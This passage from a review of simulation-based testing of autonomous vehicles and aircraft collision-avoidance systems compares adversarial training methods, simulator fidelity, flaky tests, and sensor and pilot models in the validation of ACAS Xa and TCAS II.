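| CAT's attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Escapable attacks, scenes chosen at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Escapable attacks, harder scenes more often | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The full method did best on every measure. It brought the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. The contribution of each part is less certain. Making the attacks escapable lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by only 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues had reported 13.4% for CAT on a similar set of scenes, so part of the gap between CAT's 16.0% and the full method's 11.8% may be because CAT did worse when it was rerun.

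Even the best of these cars crashed in about one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes. Some of these crashes were probably not the car's fault, as is common in replayed traffic. Still, these cars run early research policies with many failures left to remove, so the same training might improve a mature controller much less.

### Attacks and faults left out of training

A car may learn to defeat only the adversary it trained with. Nie and colleagues checked for this by testing each car against attacks from other generators. The table shows how often each car crashed:

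| Trained on | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| SAGE's attacks | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT's attacks | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Each type of attack caused the fewest crashes for the car trained on it. Compared with training on recorded traffic, training on CAT's attacks lowered the crash rate by about 16 percentage points against CAT but only 7 against each of the other two. If Nie and colleagues had tested that car only against CAT, they would have measured more than twice the benefit it had against unfamiliar attacks. Training on SAGE helped about equally against all three, perhaps because it included both mild and aggressive attacks. Against CAT's attacks, the SAGE-trained car's crash rate was one point higher than the CAT-trained car's, but this difference means little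 because the results vary by 2 to 6 points.

All these tests used the same simulator and the same source of recorded scenes, and the attackers were vehicles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. A car that can handle three ways of being cut off may still fail when a child runs into the road.

*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) shows how badly a controller can do on a new type of failure. Marquis and Farhood used random faults instead of an adversary. During training, an aileron or the rudder of the same small aircraft sometimes stuck at one of five positions, and the controller received a signal identifying the stuck surface and its position.

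A standard neural network could control the aircraft when the rudder stuck, including at positions between the ones used in training. The aircraft's largest distance from the path in each flight averaged 11.6 metres. When the rudder fluttered for up to ten seconds, which had never happened in training, that average rose to 79 metres, and in the worst flight the aircraft strayed 160 metres. A different design, in which a second network adjusts the controller's internal calculations to suit the fault, averaged 19 metres with a fluttering rudder after the same kind of training. The two designs differed by only 2 metres when the rudder stuck.

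## Whether failures found in simulation occur outside it

A simulated crash can come from a fault in the controller or an error in the simulator, and only the first is a reason to change the controller. The simulator may inaccurately model how the vehicle moves, what its sensors detect, what other people do, or how often a disturbance occurs.

Errors in the simulator's physics and sensors matter most in searches over weather, light and road shape, which are usually fixed-parameter searches. If an optimiser searches for the fog density at which a camera misses a pedestrian, the answer depends on how the simulator renders fog. Small timing errors have more effect on the results of an adversary that acts at every step. A failure it finds may require 50 disturbances in a row, and if the real car brakes slightly harder than the simulated one, every later disturbance occurs in a different situation.

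Errors in how a simulation models human behaviour most affect tests with adversaries that act at every step, because these adversaries can make a pedestrian or driver track the car in a way no real person would. Scripted traffic is also unrealistic, because it doesn't react to the car at all.

Wrong probabilities in the model affect only searches for the most likely failure and estimates of the failure rate. These errors can also be larger with an adversary that acts at every step, because they multiply across steps. If the model overstates the probability of fog by 10%, the probability of a test with one fixed fog setting is 10% too high, whereas overstating the probability of a gust by 10% at each of 50 steps makes the probability of the whole episode about 117 times too high.

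### Replaying simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests on a real track at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of part of the site in a simulator. The Apollo 3.5 driving software drove a Lincoln sedan through a right turn, both in the simulator and on the track, while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on.

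Three settings described the pedestrian: the delay before setting off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. The team ran 1,294 simulations with random settings and called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% were unsafe. The team then chose seven tests and repeated each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian:

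| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The unsafe result therefore carried over to the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and the safe result in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Each of the two unsafe tests failed at least twice on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. With only eight runs of the unsafe tests, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent. The team also took both unsafe tests from the main cluster of failures and left out others that the track equipment could not easily reproduce, so these figures may not hold for isolated failures.

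The distances matched less well between simulation and track than the verdicts did. One test had a closest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in its first track run. Another had 4.78 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. Some of this variation arose because the equipment required a person to start the dummy when a countdown ended.

To remove that error, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy had moved in four of the track runs and simulated each run five times. Averaged over the whole drive, the real and simulated paths of the car still differed by roughly 0.9 to 1.4 metres, while repeated simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope poorly.

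The same test could also fail for different reasons. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going first. Planning errors like this explained four of the six unsafe track runs, so repairing only the detection fault would not have fixed most of them.

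The experiment mainly tested the simulator's physics and sensors. The dummy followed a script in both settings, so the results don't show whether a real pedestrian would behave that way, or how often. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs, so track tests can check only a handful of the thousands of failures that a search may produce. Replaying a step-wise adversary's failure would be harder, because the equipment would have to reproduce a new movement or sensor error at every step.

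### The same test in two simulators

Rerunning a failure in a second simulator is far cheaper than trying to reproduce it on a test track. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with a camera-based system that warns the driver about pedestrians. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and kept the scene as simple as possible: a straight road, one car and one pedestrian, with no buildings or shadows.

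In each simulator, a genetic algorithm varied five fixed settings and produced 400 dangerous tests. A test counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had not detected them. The team then ran each set in the other simulator:

| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Violations that recurred in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34.1%) |
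| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (89.8%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. Differences in movement therefore caused more of the disagreement than differences in detection. Conversely, in 38 tests the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed them in Pro-SiVIC.

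PreScan may reproduce 89.8% of Pro-SiVIC's violations because it produces violations more readily over the same settings. Neither simulator was compared with a real car, so the figure does not show that Pro-SiVIC is more accurate.

Borg and colleagues also built decision trees to find out which settings cause failures, as Briand's group had done for emergency braking. In the PreScan tree, failures were associated with car speeds above 68 km/h, while in the Pro-SiVIC tree they were associated mainly with the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding clearly common to both simulators was that every test at 72 km/h or more was a violation. The settings that appear dangerous may therefore depend as much on the simulator as on the controller, even when hundreds of tests support the finding.

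Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which three lane-keeping neural networks leave their lane. They used three simulators and accepted a failure only if it recurred in all five reruns in each simulator that the search had not used. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were accepted. This rose to 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both showed a failure.

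Part of this gap comes from the check, because a failure found in one simulator had to recur in two others, while a failure found in a pair had to recur in only one more. The benefit also depended heavily on the pair and the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures passed the check for one network but only 25% for another. Searches in a single simulator usually found more failures, and for one of the networks the best single simulator produced about as many confirmed failures as the best pair. A tester could therefore search in one simulator and discard the failures that don't recur in others.

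### The same test twice in one simulator

The same test can also pass in one simulator run and fail in another, although nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated random tests in five set-ups with the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, 1% to 74% of tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one example, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In a second, a car that had driven normally left the road in a later run, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

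*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) found that 43.6% of 220 benchmark tests in CARLA gave different verdicts between runs, compared with 0.3% of 1,000 tests in the simpler simulator MetaDrive. The controllers and scenes also differed, so the simulators may not explain the whole gap. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results. Game engines such as CARLA's run many calculations in parallel to draw images faster, and these can finish in a different order each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds two causes outside the simulator, which are variation in how long a neural network takes to compute its output and delays in messages between programs.

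*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, meaning that their results varied between identical runs, and left them out of its dataset. This makes the data cleaner, but it may also discard evidence of real faults. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian only when its software responds a few milliseconds late, the same failure could occur on the road, where timing also varies.

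Unrepeatable runs affect tree search over random seeds the most, because it relies on exact replay. If the same list of seeds leads to a near miss in one run and a harmless pass in the next, the tree's averages combine results from different situations. A genetic algorithm searching over fixed parameters may also breed new tests from one that scored well only by chance.

Testers can reduce the problem by repeating each test. A test that fails one time in five has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, but ten runs take ten times as long. Amini and colleagues compared random testing with and without such repeats, and found between 12 and 888 more failures with them. They conclude that failure counts are an unreliable way to compare test methods when the simulator is flaky. One of their five set-ups was CARLA with TransFuser, the combination that Haq and colleagues used to compare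 MORLOT with other methods.

They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. For three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%. An F1 score combines the share of flaky tests that a classifier finds with the share of tests it flags that are actually flaky. A tester could use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat.

### Sensor errors and slow pilots in aircraft encounters

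For aircraft, the best evidence concerns the models of sensors and pilots. Validation studies of collision-avoidance systems have mostly simulated each encounter once, with perfect sensors and standard pilot responses. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues point out in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (2020) that these studies fix the features of an encounter at the start and leave out noise that arises during it.

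Analysts usually correct for altimeter error after the simulation, by adding a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. The combined error of both altimeters has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. If two aircraft pass 150 feet apart vertically in the simulation, there is a 25% chance that the true distance is under 100 feet. The analyst then counts the encounter as a quarter of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), provided the aircraft are also close enough horizontally.

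This correction assumes that the error doesn't change what the aircraft do. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) tested that assumption at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, by putting the errors into the simulation. The study compared TCAS II, the current system, with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airliners. A later paper by Stroeve, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, gives an example in which two aircraft are descending and only one pilot follows advisories. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises this pilot to keep descending, then five seconds later to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With sensor errors, it sometimes advises the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC follows. The usual correction would need an altimeter error of about 17 standard deviations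 to produce that result.

The study used four sets of 50,000 artificial encounters, in which both aircraft had the same system and would have had an NMAC without it. The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rose when the simulation included altimeter errors, compared with adding them afterwards:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
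| Changes in climb or descent | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

ACAS Xa resolved nearly all encounters that involved only turns, so the 63% is a relative increase on a low starting value. The encounters also weren't weighted by how often they occur, so the table gives no collision rate for real airspace. But the usual estimate was never too high in these tests, and wherever the two methods differed, it was further off for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that the developers tuned ACAS Xa with simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards, which may have made it less robust to errors that occur during an encounter. Stroeve and colleagues had argued for this reason that validators should build their own models of uncertainty instead of copying the designers'.

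Pilots mattered more than sensors. In the standard model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), pilots respond to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after two and a half. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites radar data from 20 large US airports, excluding parallel approaches, in which pilots followed only 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. A survey of 3,800 pilots gave a much higher estimate, with about 89% of advisories followed.

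Conventional studies allow for this with a weighted average:

P = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(one does not respond)

Here R is the response rate, and the two terms on the right are NMAC probabilities. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. If R is 62% and the pilots decide independently, this happens in 14% of encounters. Both pilots respond in 38%, but the formula gives that case a weight of 62%.

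Responding late to an advisory can be worse than ignoring it. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored every advisory. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision (NMAC), because the pilot began to follow the first advisory just as the system reversed it. Across the four sets, pilots not responding had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

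The stress tests of ACAS X by Lee and colleagues also assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. The failures they found are more credible because they don't depend on a disobedient pilot or a faulty altimeter, but the search could not find failures that depend on either. NLR's random errors can produce some of these, though rare combinations would still take many runs to appear.

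### Simulation as evidence for approval

Aviation authorities already rely heavily on simulation for collision avoidance. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), compares a modified ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. An event that occurs once in a billion hours would appear about 30 times in that many hours, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. But that margin covers only chance variation, and a wrong pilot model would bias the result no matter how many hours were simulated.

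ICAO's standards partly address this by prescribing the models. According to Stroeve and colleagues, they specify a standard pilot model, a standard set of encounters, and error distributions for range, bearing and altitude. This lets authorities compare two systems under the same assumptions, but it doesn't establish that the pilot model behaves like real pilots. The technical standards for TCAS II and ACAS Xa use different altimeter errors from ICAO's.

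Adversarial search supplements the usual validation of aircraft collision avoidance systems. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* describes the usual procedure as running the old and new systems on large sets of recorded or randomly generated encounters and comparing their rates of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and alerts. This procedure does not include an adversary, but the US Federal Aviation Administration used adaptive stress testing alongside other methods for ACAS X.

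Stroeve reads EASA's definition of artificial intelligence as broad enough to cover both the rules of TCAS II and the optimised tables of ACAS Xa. EASA's framework for such systems emphasises human oversight, and Stroeve concludes that certification should evaluate the pilots, sensors and software together.

Borg and colleagues noted in 2020 that ISO/PAS 21448, then a candidate international standard for hazards that arise without a component failing, included simulation among the main ways to test self-driving cars. They recommended that test plans use more than one simulator and that testers choose scores that depend little on a simulator's internal workings. In their experiment, the pedestrian's distance from the warning zone in front of the car differed least between the two simulators, and the estimated time to collision differed most.
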